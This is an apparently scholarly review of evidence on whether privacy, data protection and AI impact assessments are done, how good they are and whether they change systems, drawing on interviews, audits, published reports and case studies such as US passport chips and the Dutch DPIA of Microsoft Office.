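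There is some evidence that publicity affects what people write. Iwaya and colleagues cite a practitioner, Waters, who described tension over final reports when clients wanted to mask the main problems so that critics could make less use of them. This supports the case for confidentiality, but it also means that anyone studying published reports may miss problems the assessor found. How much publication reduces candour on average is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to compare public and confidential assessments of similar projects.

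The usual reply is that organisations could publish a summary. One interviewee recommends this to clients, and another suggests blog posts in simple language. Residents can learn from a summary which risks the council found and what it did about them, without seeing a diagram of the network. A summary does much less to reduce reporting bias, because the council still decides what to include and has no more reason than before to write about a project it dropped.

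A public register of assessments would help reduce reporting bias. Edwards, a practitioner in New Zealand, pointed out in 2012 that no central registry of PIAs existed, and Wright and De Hert suggested repositories that a regulator could manage. Hansen and colleagues want researchers to study an open repository that protects confidential information, mainly so that organisations can learn from each other's DPIAs. A register meant only to reduce reporting bias could be much simpler than such a repository, with one line for each assessment giving the project, the start date and, later, the decision. Organisations would have to enter each assessment when it starts, before anyone knows the result, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

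An entry like this contains no passwords or admissions of wrongdoing. A company might still want to hide a new product from its rivals, but the regulator could withhold the entry until the product is launched or cancelled. In the invented example, a register would show readers of the 27 public reports that another 73 assessments exist. Even without seeing the decisions, they would know that between 15 and 88 of the 100 assessments had influence. Researchers could narrow that range by reading a random sample of the 73 under a confidentiality agreement.

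The GDPR does not require organisations to send regulators a full list of their DPIAs. Canada comes closer to a full list by requiring departments to publish the final result of each Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but if a department abandons a system early, there may never be a final result to publish.

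## What practitioners and regulators say in interviews and surveys

Organisations publish so few assessments that researchers usually have to ask practitioners how the work is done. The fullest recent account comes from Wairimu and colleagues, who interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries in early 2025. Nineteen worked in Europe. The interviewees had between four and 29 years of experience and had worked on between two and about a thousand assessments.

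The study avoids several faults common in this field. The team published its questions, let participants correct their transcripts, and had three researchers analyse the first transcript separately, although one of them then analysed the other 25 alone. The interviewers didn't keep strictly to their list of questions, so the number of people who discussed each topic varies. If five people mention a problem, the other 21 may have disagreed or may never have discussed it.

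### Home-made methods and late starts

Fourteen of the 26 interviewees said they had developed their own method, either for their organisation or for clients. This is partly because there was little guidance on DPIAs when the GDPR took effect. One adviser remembered that "everybody was just learning from one another". Two interviewees now want a common standard, and one of them would like a single method for the whole EU.

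The council with the water meters, using its own method, might write better questions about water use than any general template contains. But if the next town uses a different form with different risk scales, a regulator can't easily tell which of the two schemes is riskier. Bought software doesn't solve this, according to one American consultant, who complained that its high, medium and low ratings rest on opinion.

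The interviewees also disagreed about how thorough assessments are. Of the 24 who discussed this, 11 called their own approach detailed, and 12 used a lightweight version or had seen others use one. Several who had seen the lightweight version thought it was close to box-ticking. One engineer had given up on PIAs as "just not substantial enough" and preferred threat modelling, in which a team works through the ways a system could fail or be abused.

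Five people said that organisations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought, and one of them added that the system is then harder to change. However, Wairimu and colleagues include only three people under late starts in their list of the challenges participants named. The counts differ in a similar way for two other habits.

| Habit | People who said it happens | People who named it as a challenge |
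|---|---|---|
| Starting the assessment late | 5 | 3 |
| Not reviewing it after completion | 6 | 2 |
| Keeping the report private | 10 | 2 |

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. People also tend not to complain about things they consider normal, so their complaints don't reliably show how common a practice is. For example, a privacy officer who has never published a report may not see secrecy as a problem.

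### Whose risk the assessors have in mind

Of the twenty-one interviewees who discussed whether organisations consult the people affected, eleven said this happens rarely or never. Five did involve them. Six said they consult the employee council, which can represent staff but not customers or the residents of 400 homes with new water meters.

The reasons for not involving the people affected were mostly practical. Clients saw no point in it, a company might have millions of customers, or the product was still secret. Only five of the 26 recommended involving those affected. Similarly, 17% of respondents to the survey by Hansen and colleagues reported that their DPIA team includes a representative of the people affected.

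Interviewees also said that assessments concentrate on risks to the organisation, even though several of them described a DPIA as a study of risks to people's rights. If the council's team asks what could go wrong for the council, it will think of fines and bad press. It may never list the risk that a volunteer tells a woman's daughter that her mother slept until eleven, because that would not harm the council. One researcher had met many colleagues who worried only about hackers and so overlooked what the organisation itself might do with the data.

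This complaint predates the GDPR. For *Privacy Impact Assessments in Practice*, Van Puijenbroek and Hoepman (2017) interviewed data protection officers at 14 Dutch organisations the year before the regulation took effect. According to Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, these officers' assessments focused on effects on the business rather than the rights of the people whose data it held.

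Wairimu and colleagues borrowed some of their questions from the Dutch study, which could exaggerate the similarity between the two sets of answers. But none of the borrowed questions is about whose risks the assessors consider, so the agreement on this point is probably genuine. Professionals were still describing the same habit eight years after the Dutch study and seven years into the GDPR.

Twenty-four people named benefits, mostly to the organisation. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, eight a clearer view of what the organisation does with data, and six greater awareness among staff. The clearer view is the most believable of these, because privacy officers see it happen while mapping the data flows.

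Fifteen interviewees named benefits to the people affected. Nine of them mentioned finding and reducing risks, and seven mentioned protecting people or their rights. Some of these answers describe an aim. A lawyer in Kenya, for instance, said that protecting human rights *should* be a benefit. Wairimu and colleagues report no interviewee who could point to a harm that an assessment had prevented.

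### Good enough, and then what?

Twelve of the 26 interviewees said they had no explicit criterion for deciding whether an assessment is good enough. Nine checked whether the assessors had identified risks and matched them with safeguards, and nine relied on completeness, for example whether every question had an answer. Neither check would catch a false answer. One interviewee said it is very hard to know how accurate the answers are without testing, and that many privacy teams have nobody trained to audit them. Another said that a good template makes people fill in the legal basis for using the data but can't stop them from entering the wrong one.

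This makes it hard to interpret the ratings that Hansen and colleagues collected. Of their 29 respondents, 17 rated their organisation's DPIA results good or very good, 11 acceptable and one poor. Those ratings may be fair, but if nearly half of such professionals have no standard to judge by, the ratings reflect respondents' confidence more than the quality of the results.

Following up the recommendations is another weak point. Eleven interviewees discussed checking that colleagues had put the safeguards in place. Six follow up themselves, and one used the bargaining power of a group of institutions to win audit rights, so that independent auditors could check, for example, whether a supplier deletes data on time. The other four knew little or nothing about what happened next, or took no part in it. Several people blamed how organisations divide up work. For example, an engineer who is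 supposed to shorten a data storage period has a main job to do, and nobody asks about the storage period again. One consultant said that clients set the finished document aside and forget it.

Outside pressure also seems weak. Seven people named poor enforcement as a challenge, and most of them said regulators don't follow up on DPIAs. Only three discussed the duty to consult the regulator when a high risk remains, and they described the rule more than their experience of it. A Dutch adviser wanted regulators to answer consultation requests within a fixed time. The GDPR already sets a deadline, so either regulators miss it or they often pause it to ask for more information.

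### Earlier views, from 2013 to 2019

Regulators' own views are less well documented. The best source is still the survey of EU data protection authorities that Wright and Wadhwa published in 2013. Zarrabi and colleagues describe what appears to be the same survey and report that many member states wanted a method that was streamlined, quick and easy to use.

That wish was reasonable if the aim was to get more organisations to do assessments. It fits less well with what professionals said in 2025, when several associated the quick versions with box-ticking. Regulators who want both wide uptake and careful work may have to accept less of one to get more of the other from a single form.

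Two sets of focus groups show how opinions shifted when DPIAs became compulsory. *Challenges in assessing privacy impact* (Ferra, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reports on discussions with 16 privacy professionals in January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect. Zarrabi and colleagues put the same questions to a second group in November 2019, 18 months after it took effect.

In the first round, participants called the process overcomplicated and time-consuming, and had trouble measuring privacy risks. By the second round, they thought awareness of data protection had improved, but they said templates helped mainly to demonstrate compliance and did less to make anyone think about data protection. Most privacy professionals had no training in risk assessment, and they found it harder to judge how likely a harm was than how bad it would be. Participants also had new complaints, including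 that organisations don't have to publish the results.

This before-and-after comparison covers opinions, not projects. The second group had about ten members, only some of whom had been in the first, so a few talkative newcomers could account for some of the change. The pattern is still plausible, because a legal duty can make everyone aware of an assessment within months, while the skill to do it well takes years to spread.

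### The first fundamental rights assessments

Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 people, five of whom had already done a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Sixteen had not done one or did not know the term, and five didn't say. Article 27 of the AI Act did not yet apply to anyone, so the five who had done one did so before it could require them to. Their experience can't show how an organisation will behave if it does a FRIA only because the law requires it.

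Three interviewees said that there was too little guidance or no accepted method. A privacy manager in Brazil expected problems with overlapping responsibilities, because a privacy team that starts assessing other rights may be doing another team's job. A researcher who had struggled to measure data protection risks expected human rights risks to be even harder to measure.

The most specific objection concerned deployers' limited power over providers. The deployer has to do the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but the provider built the system and is often much larger. A deployer might therefore do an excellent assessment and still have no good way to act on it. Suppose a council finds that its alert software works badly for people who shower in the evening, because the supplier trained it on households that wash in the morning. The council can ask for a fix, add a daily phone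 call or cancel the contract, but it can't retrain the model.

Several people worried about the number of assessments. A German security specialist called this "assessment fatigue" and described the FRIA as "just one more thing to do". Others mentioned paperwork, cost and overlapping laws. Eight people discussed combining the FRIA with the DPIA, partly to save time and money. Companies had already begun to do something similar with other AI assessments. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), 40% of organisations build them on top of their PIAs.

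Assessment fatigue is a prediction, and not everyone agreed with it. A Swedish specialist welcomed the extra assessments because, in their experience, people in IT rarely do the right thing unprompted. Combining the forms would reduce the work, but the FRIA would then have the same flaws as the DPIA. If the council's DPIA considers only risks to the council, adding three questions about discrimination won't make it take the residents into account.

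### Old and new complaints from AI assessors

Two studies examine AI assessments within the organisations that carry them out. The first, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), is based on 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviews with eight of its staff. A colleague trained for the purpose helped product teams answer more than two dozen questions about the systems that recommend music, personalise the service and manage subscriptions. The teams found some specific problems. One model compiled an artist's best tracks but left out artists who had released too few. Users in countries where the service was new got worse recommendations because the company had less data about them.

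The second study, *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), covers more companies in less detail. It draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. Berrick wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit whose members include many of those companies. Berrick writes of "many" or "some" organisations without giving counts, so the study is useful for learning which problems exist but not how common they are.

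Privacy officers would recognize many of the problems these companies reported. Teams at the streaming company lacked the time and engineers to run tests, and struggled to put the work ahead of other product commitments. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 59% of respondents chose lack of time as one of their three biggest challenges with DPIAs. The missing quality criterion is a problem here too. The streaming teams had no agreed threshold for when a measured disparity was bad enough to act on, and Berrick found that companies often can't tell whether they have reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

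The people affected are missing here too. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that future work must address how to involve people who may have experienced harm. Many of the people Berrick consulted said that companies also use AI assessments to guard against risks to the business, such as the loss of trade secrets.

Suppliers were already a problem in privacy work. One professional told Wairimu and colleagues that vendors often keep their PIAs vague on purpose. An AI supplier may be unable to answer questions even if it wants to. Berrick points out that the data behind a large model can be too vast to inspect, and that the developer may not be able to explain how the model produces its results. The firm that sells the finished product may know even less, because it bought the model from someone else. Some companies said, though, that developers had begun to share more information.

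Other difficulties have no close equivalent in the privacy interviews:

- A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that an assessor can't list them all, let alone estimate how likely each one is to cause harm.
- A chatbot that passes its tests may behave differently once real users start typing, so many companies repeat the assessment at several stages.
- Staff at the streaming company did not know how to measure fairness, or whether a model's poor results in a region came from biased data.

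Measuring fairness can also conflict with privacy. To find out whether the council's software misses more falls among women than among men, someone has to record who is a woman. A privacy assessor used to telling colleagues to collect less data may now have to approve collecting more. One adviser told Wairimu and colleagues about a similar conflict between collecting little data and training an accurate and fair model.

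Large organisations add a further complication. At the streaming company, one team's model often fed another's, and no team could see the whole chain. A team that found a problem in the data it received had little power to make the upstream team fix it, just as a deployer has little power over a provider.

### Asking whether the system changed

Wairimu and colleagues and Ashar and colleagues both had a chance to gather evidence on whether PIAs influence system design. The interview guide for the 2025 study includes a question, taken from van Puijenbroek and Hoepman, about whether a PIA had led to changes in the information system, but the findings do not include a count of the answers. Two interviewees said they stop or block risky projects, and others described assigning safeguards to colleagues, but none of them indicated how often a design changes.

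The streaming company's form had a similar question about whether the team had made any changes to address potential harms and, if not, what it could do. Ashar and colleagues describe the answers together, so readers can't tell which models teams had retrained and which they might retrain. They credit the assessments with better recommendations and search, less use of data and additional safety mechanisms, but don't say how many of the 107 assessments led to any of these. They also helped run the assessments. A streaming company constantly tries to improve its recommendations, and without a group of similar teams that did no assessment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

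They also admit that the assessments did not always lead to action, and that some staff lost interest when they couldn't see what the work was for. Berrick describes another obstacle. Companies are under pressure to adopt AI, so when a risk manager warns that a use is very risky, senior managers may reply that the risk manager's job is to manage the risk. Sometimes that is good advice, since a safeguard may be all the project needs. If senior managers always reply this way, though, an assessment can change a system's details but can't stop the system.

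Interviews would be more informative if researchers asked each person about their last three assessments instead of assessments in general, because people would be less likely to recall only the dramatic ones. Researchers could also separately ask the engineers on the same projects what they changed and why. This could reveal useful disagreements. For example, a privacy officer might recall persuading the team to switch to hourly readings, while an engineer says they switched because the batteries were running out.

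Even good interviews with professionals would reveal little about outcomes, because the people who do assessments seldom hear what happens afterwards. For example, a burglar might use leaked water meter readings to choose a house months after a council's privacy officer signed the assessment. The victim would call the police, who would have no reason to ask about water meters, so the privacy officer would probably never find out.

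## What audits and published assessment reports show

Auditors can check privacy officers' recollections against written records. Auditors and outside readers of published reports have produced the best available figures on how often assessments are done, and some useful figures on their quality. They have learned much less about whether assessments change designs, because that is harder to measure than whether an assessment is missing.

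### Reading the reports

*Privacy impact assessment reports* (Wadhwa, 2012) examined the strengths, weaknesses and impacts of PIA reports from five countries. Wadhwa believed it was the first published review of its kind. He considered finished reports the best evidence of how organisations carry out PIAs, but wanted more case studies to find out how closely assessors follow their country's official method. *How Good are PIA Reports* (2014) does this for the United Kingdom by comparing British reports with the ICO's PIA handbook.

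A handbook is a reasonable standard for judging whether assessors followed instructions, but not whether they described the system accurately. Both studies also relied on what organisations had released. British reports were hard to find, and a related project described by Wright (2012) used ten PIA reports as case studies.

A regulator can avoid this problem by demanding the reports. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which have a duty very similar to Article 35 under a separate regulation. In 2024 its staff asked 72 of these bodies for their two latest DPIAs, or the latest ten from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. Because the request was for the latest DPIAs, the bodies couldn't choose their best ones. The staff received 79, and *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents the preliminary results.

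| What the reviewers found | DPIAs, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| No adequate assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 |
| Necessity and proportionality section below the legal minimum | 15 |
| Some record of the data protection officer's input | 45 |
| Record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 |

47% of the DPIAs fell short on what distinguishes a DPIA from a security review. Some assessors had analysed the wrong risks, and the reviewers saw too much reliance on information security. The documents themselves match what professionals said in interviews about whose risks assessors consider. The figure of three for consultation is less certain, because an official may have talked to staff representatives without recording it.

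The reviewers also found numerical risk scores with no explanation of how the assessors reached them, and one DPIA that referred to "possible measures" without naming any. Some bodies had outsourced their DPIAs, but none of the good practices the reviewers picked out came from those.

The sample omits some of the riskiest processing. EDPS staff asked only for DPIAs on which the body had decided not to consult them formally, and the EDPS excluded police and criminal justice work from the final report.

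An earlier review, EDPS (2020), collected 17 finished DPIAs, between five and 55 pages long. Several EU bodies had assessed security cameras at buildings on likely protest routes, and a careful reader could see that almost none of them mentioned that filming might discourage people from demonstrating.

American federal PIAs are easier to collect because agencies have to publish them. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) gathered 499 from five agencies to build a test for AI models. They needed documents that kept the privacy analysis separate from the system description, and used a language model to sort them. Only 73 qualified. Another 65 mixed the two, and in the remaining 361 the model could not reliably isolate the analysis by section.

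This exercise sorted the assessments without grading them, since an agency can discuss a risk sensibly under a heading about data retention. But members of the public will often have to search for what the agency thought could go wrong.

The 73 well-structured PIAs contain 451 passages about risks, 831 about safeguards and 95 statements that the agency had identified no risk. A reader can't tell from these statements whether the agency looked carefully and found nothing or didn't look. Security failure and unauthorised access is the most common topic among the risks, at about 35%. This is a legitimate worry, but an IT department would have had it without a PIA.

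### Canada's audit of 2007

Canada's federal government has required PIAs since May 2002, through a Treasury Board policy rather than a statute. Five years later, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada audited nine institutions, including the tax agency and the federal police, and asked 47 others to assess themselves. It published the results in *Assessing the Privacy Impacts of Programs, Plans, and Policies* (2007).

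The auditors could not measure how many PIAs were missing because most departments kept no adequate record of which projects needed one. Relying on anecdotal evidence, they judged that omissions were few compared with the number of projects that used personal information. This estimate deserves little weight because 64% of survey respondents had no process for identifying everything that needed a privacy analysis, and a department without such a process cannot know what it missed.

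The auditors found it easier to see when PIAs were late. They noted "numerous cases" in which staff had started the PIA well after the design stage, and in several institutions the PIA came well after the full launch, but they gave no total. They also doubted their measure of lateness, because a report's date doesn't show when staff did the thinking behind it. In their view, a report that comes out soon after launch and explains how the department dealt with every risk is probably better than one finished on time that doesn't.

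The most valuable part of the audit checked whether departments had carried out the risk-reduction plans in a sample of PIAs from the previous five years. Departments had dealt with most of the high-risk problems before launch or within a reasonable time, but many medium-risk problems were still open, in some cases more than a year after launch. The auditors warned that the sample might not be representative. The check also can't show whether departments would have fixed the high-risk problems without the PIAs, but it is better evidence of the PIAs' influence than a privacy officer's impression.

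European auditors may find this kind of check easier in future. In the EDPB's draft template, assessors mark each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or fully implemented, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*. The template is optional, though, and the EDPB released it almost eight years after the GDPR took effect, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026).

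The commissioner's office had problems too. Departments had to send it every PIA. The Treasury Board Secretariat suggested six weeks for a review, but the office often took about 18 months. It had one full-time reviewer and a backlog of nearly two years, so a department that did everything on time could launch its programme long before it got the office's advice.

Auditors often choose institutions they suspect of problems, which can make compliance look worse than it is overall, but doesn't always. The Canadian team chose its nine institutions partly because their earlier PIAs suggested non-compliance, yet they scored higher than the others. On a scale from 0 (no PIA process at all) to 5, four of the nine audited institutions were at level 1 or 2, while 83% of survey respondents put themselves at those levels. The team had also favoured institutions that handle a lot of sensitive data, which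 probably have more privacy staff than a museum or a small tribunal.

The Treasury Board Secretariat agreed with most of the audit's recommendations, promised a central collection of PIAs, and said it would explore a public index later. In a second audit, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009), alongside another officer of Parliament, examined how selected institutions managed privacy more generally. PIAs still had no basis in statute when the commissioner's guide, *Expectations: OPC's Guide to the Privacy Impact Assessment Process* (2023), repeated a recommendation that Parliament write them into the Privacy Act.

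### The American count

The United States has a statute on privacy impact assessments and an official count of them. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, collects figures from agencies every year. Its *Fiscal Year 2008 Report to Congress* covers three years for the 25 largest agencies.

| Fiscal year | Systems with identifiable information | Systems that needed a PIA | Systems with a PIA | Missing | Share done |
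|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2,870 | 1,321 | 1,113 | 208 | 84% |
| 2007 | 3,259 | 1,826 | 1,525 | 301 | 84% |
| 2008 | 3,505 | 2,002 | 1,850 | 152 | 92% |

These are the best uptake figures for any compulsory PIA, and they are fairly high. But the agencies supplied them and also decided which systems needed a PIA. In 2008 they exempted 1,503 systems with identifiable information. Many of those exemptions were no doubt correct, since the law applies only to new or substantially changed technology. But if agencies had wrongly exempted just 200 systems that had no PIA, the true rate for 2008 would have been 84%, the same as the year before.

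The count also doesn't show when each assessment was done. Suppose 40 councils have to assess their water-meter schemes and 32 have done so. If the other eight write their reports a year after installing the meters, uptake rises from 80% to 100%, even though the meters stay the same.

In 2007, inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, rated the quality of the privacy impact assessment process at 23 agencies. They judged it satisfactory or better at 19, poor at three and failing at one. A year later, they judged it satisfactory or better at 24 of 25. One of their reports, from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, is titled *The Department's Privacy Impact Assessment Process Is Generally Implemented Well* (2008).

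These ratings seem to conflict with Clarke's low opinion of American PIAs, but he and the inspectors were probably judging different things. An inspector asked to rate a process can reasonably pass an agency that has a procedure, follows it and posts the results, even if its PIAs reveal little about how the systems will affect people.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 99 health department systems for preparing for and responding to pandemics. It reported that 68 of them held personal information and that 15 of those 68, or 22%, had no PIA, compared with 8% in OMB's figures for 2008. GAO started from every system that held personal information, in one department, and agencies may set up systems in a hurry during a pandemic, so the difference isn't evidence that compliance has declined.

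GAO's wider review, *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022), found that the 24 agencies it covered had generally established policies for conducting PIAs. But agencies and outside experts told GAO that PIAs are limited because staff don't always start them early enough to affect decisions, and because privacy offices don't know about every system that holds personal information and can't hold colleagues accountable for producing the assessments. If a privacy office doesn't know about a system, the uptake figures may omit it entirely instead of counting its PIA as missing.

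Agencies have been slow to act on this kind of advice. Almost 60% of the privacy recommendations GAO had made since 2010 were still open in early 2023, according to the headline of Government Executive's *Almost 60% of GAO's Privacy Recommendations Since 2010 Are Unresolved* (2023). Those recommendations cover privacy in general, not only PIAs.

### A ten-million-euro fine

European regulators can fine an organisation that breaches Article 35. On 6 November 2025 the Spanish regulator fined Aena, which runs the country's airports, €10,043,002 over a facial recognition pilot at several of them. It was the largest fine in Spain to date and the 43rd largest of the 3,042 fines counted in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's entry on the case, *Aena, S.M.E., S.A*.

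The tracker's summary lists Aena's offence as failing to carry out a DPIA, but the wording of two news reports suggests that Aena had prepared one and the regulator found it inadequate. Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025) refers to the lack of a *valid* assessment, one that examined whether the measure was necessary, suitable and proportionate. Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at Prat airport* similarly refers to the lack of an assessment that met all the legal requirements. A researcher who worked only from the tracker would record a missing assessment when the dispute was at least partly about quality.

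Aena said that no passenger data had leaked, called the offence an "alleged breach of a formal obligation" and announced that it would appeal the ten-million-euro fine in court. A DPIA is more than paperwork, because it requires an airport to ask whether it needs to scan faces when a boarding pass would do. The absence of a leak doesn't answer that question. The fine doesn't show what Aena would have built after a better assessment.

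Fines also cannot show how common missing DPIAs are, because a missing DPIA may come to light only if a regulator is already investigating. Data breaches tend to produce victims and complaints, and the Spanish regulator's fines in 2025 mainly concerned breaches, according to the law firm CMS.

### What compulsion did to uptake

None of these sources has figures from before the legal duty existed, which researchers would need to see what the duty adds. Congress passed the American law in 2002, but the series begins with fiscal 2006, which OMB (2007) described as the first year with privacy performance data. The duty was therefore already several years old when the rise from 84% to 92% took place.

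In 2005 OMB also began rating agencies on privacy in its quarterly scorecard and asking about it in their annual security reports. Agencies may have written more PIAs because OMB was counting them, although three years of figures with no comparison group can't establish that. The same pressure would also have encouraged agencies to classify borderline systems as exempt.

The number of DPIAs by EU institutions almost certainly grew, but by less than García Sánchez's comparison implies. García Sánchez contrasted the 17 that the institutions had finished by 2020 with the 242 they had carried out between 2018 and 2024. The 17 were only the texts that the EDPS received in 2020 after asking each body for its latest two, and four bodies had finished more than two. Some older processing also had a grace period until the end of 2020.

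In the 2024 survey, 31 of the 72 bodies had no DPIA to report, though some may not have needed one. EU bodies use a short form to decide whether to do a DPIA, and many reported that their projects had scored below the two-point threshold. The EDPS questioned one of these forms, for a system that tracked Covid-19 symptoms among staff. The system had scored one point, for sensitive data, and a second would have led to a DPIA. The official had answered "no" on vulnerable people, although the records also covered symptoms in household members, who might be children.

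Companies also produced few DPIAs at first. *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018* (2018) reports a survey of nearly 500 privacy professionals in the year the GDPR took effect. Most of those subject to the regulation had produced fewer than five DPIAs under it, and some had produced none. That could mean widespread neglect or few new high-risk projects in the first months.

The clearest sign that legal force matters comes from the Canadian departments. The same offices often handled both PIAs, which only policy required, and requests for access to government records, which statute required. Auditors found that in departments without dedicated privacy specialists, the access requests tended to get the resources, leaving too few for PIAs. This observation covers only a few offices and doesn't measure the effect of legal force, but it does compare two duties funded from the same budget.

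The Canadian policy was also enforced partly through funding. A department that needed the Treasury Board's approval for a large project had to consider whether the project required a PIA and provide the final report before it got the money. The auditors thought this gave some assurance that large projects would not miss a required PIA. They thought missing PIAs were most likely among smaller changes to existing programmes, which didn't need that approval. An AI rule enforced only through funding or procurement would have the same gap whenever a supplier updates a model under an existing contract.

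## Cases in which an assessment did or did not change a system

Audits seldom show whether an assessment changed a design. Finding out usually requires following one project from the assessment to the final decision, then asking what else could have caused any change. Few researchers have done this. The best-known attempt compares two American agencies that wanted to use the same technology under the same PIA law.

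### Two agencies and one kind of chip

Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, studied two plans to put radio chips in travel documents. A machine can read these chips from a distance without the holder noticing. The State Department wanted them in American passports. The Department of Homeland Security wanted them in a form that foreign visitors carry, so that its US-VISIT system could record when visitors crossed a land border.

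The State Department's PIA was a page and a half long. It did not mention the chip technology, identify any privacy risk or discuss alternatives. Internal documents show that officials had discussed at least one risk, "skimming" (reading a chip without the holder's knowledge), as early as January 2003. But the department did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after finishing the PIA. That same month it published a proposed rule that rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. But a skimmer could read the chip without opening the passport, and so could pick an American out of a crowd.

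After public criticism, the department added shielding to the passport's cover, encryption, and a code that limits access to authorised readers, and the launch slipped by a year. The PIA probably did not cause these changes, because it never identified the problem. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that comments on a nearly finished plan tend to produce minor changes. The department never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip.

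Homeland Security published two PIAs for US-VISIT, one of 8 pages and one of 33. They described the data flows and access controls, and listed threats and safeguards in charts. The department's privacy chief also met privacy and immigration groups, and Bamberger and Mulligan report that the groups' concerns influenced later PIAs and the final design. The chip in the visitor's form held only a number that pointed to a record in the department's database, so someone who skimmed the chip would not have obtained a name or photograph.

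The PIAs differ sharply in quality, but the evidence that they changed the systems is weaker. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the first PIA on 4 January 2004, when it first deployed US-VISIT, too late to shape that version. Both PIAs date from 2004 and the formal notice about the chips followed in July 2005, so it is unclear how much they influenced the chip's design.

In February 2007 the department abandoned the chips. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped the scrutiny that led to this decision. However, tests had found the chips unreliable, and the GAO had concluded that the technology couldn't show that the person leaving was the one who had entered. Those failures could have ended the project without any PIA.

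### Why Homeland Security did better

Bamberger and Mulligan credit three conditions, starting with the standing of the privacy chief, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her post by statute, and it was the first of its kind in the federal government. She reported directly to the head of the department and kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, the senior official responsible for privacy was an assistant secretary with many other duties.

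Kelly also hired expert staff, including lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked, and placed privacy officers in operating units such as US-VISIT. These people could question a design while colleagues were still working on it.

The third condition was outside oversight. Kelly persuaded the head of the department to set up a committee of experts, mostly from business and universities, who met quarterly and questioned officials about their projects. Officials who expect such questions have a reason to think through objections in advance. But the department announced the first members in February 2005, after it had published both PIAs, so the committee can't be the reason those two were good.

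Homeland Security had all three advantages to a greater degree than the State Department, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most. Homeland Security was also a new department, where a privacy office could establish itself before routines were fixed. Much of the account of what happened internally comes from an interview with Kelly, who had an interest in how it was told.

After Kelly resigned, her post stood empty for ten months. Her successor had less experience of privacy policy, and a new head of department moved authority to a central policy office. Bamberger and Mulligan take this as a sign that the earlier success depended on particular people. Some of that success lasted, though. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2008), an advocacy group, told the Senate that Homeland Security's PIAs were 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were one or two.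 Longer PIAs aren't necessarily better, but a one-page PIA has little room for analysis.

In fiscal 2006, Homeland Security had no compliant PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. Ranking the two departments by these uptake figures would have put State ahead, although Homeland Security did better on quality.

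The White House's guidance also let agencies decide whether to do privacy impact assessments for systems that held data only on foreigners, so Homeland Security could probably have skipped the better of the two assessments. One pair of cases can't show that compulsion lowers quality, but the same legal duty clearly led to assessments of different quality.

### A buyer with 300,000 workstations

The Dutch government found a way to make a supplier respond to an assessment. Its justice ministry paid a consultancy, Privacy Company, to carry out a DPIA of Microsoft Office. According to Privacy Company's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting*, the assessors found that Office sent many types of personal data to Microsoft and that system administrators could neither prevent nor review this. Microsoft also reserved the right to use the data for its own purposes.

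The Dutch ministry's negotiators buy software for about 300,000 government workstations (Privacy Company, *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, 2018). They agreed on an improvement plan with Microsoft before the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft Office came out in November 2018 (Dutch government, *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*, 2019). New privacy terms followed in May 2019.

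Privacy Company then reassessed the software. Its *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* reports that by June 2019 Microsoft had remedied all eight risks in the installed version of Office through technical, organisational and contractual measures. The web and mobile versions still lacked these measures in July. Microsoft had mistakenly believed that the new terms did not apply to all the data from its mobile apps.

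This is better evidence of influence than the American comparison because the assessors listed specific risks, the supplier agreed to address them, and the assessors checked the product. The delay with the web and mobile versions also suggests that the assessment had an effect, since those versions would probably have changed at about the same time if Microsoft had simply been adapting all its products to the GDPR. Press coverage of the published DPIA can't explain a plan agreed before publication, although the prospect of bad publicity may have helped.

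Bargaining power is harder to rule out as an explanation for the new terms. They covered only central government bodies and agencies under the ministry's contract, according to a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. Other organisations could read the same DPIA but did not get the same terms by doing so, and Privacy Company advised them to negotiate similar guarantees themselves, preferably through a professional association.

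Regulators were also putting pressure on Microsoft. The Dutch data protection authority had investigated Windows 10 in 2017, and the DPIA built on that work. By 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor was examining Microsoft's contracts with EU institutions. The most likely explanation is that the DPIA showed the negotiators what to ask for, while the size of the contract and the threat of enforcement gave Microsoft reasons to agree. Without the DPIA, the negotiators might have had the same bargaining power but no clear idea which data flows to object to.

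The Dutch case also qualifies the usual advice to start assessments early. The government assessed software it was already using and still got changes, because Microsoft updates Office regularly and the ministry could renegotiate the contract. A council that has already installed 400 water meters may not be able to get them updated or renegotiate its contract.

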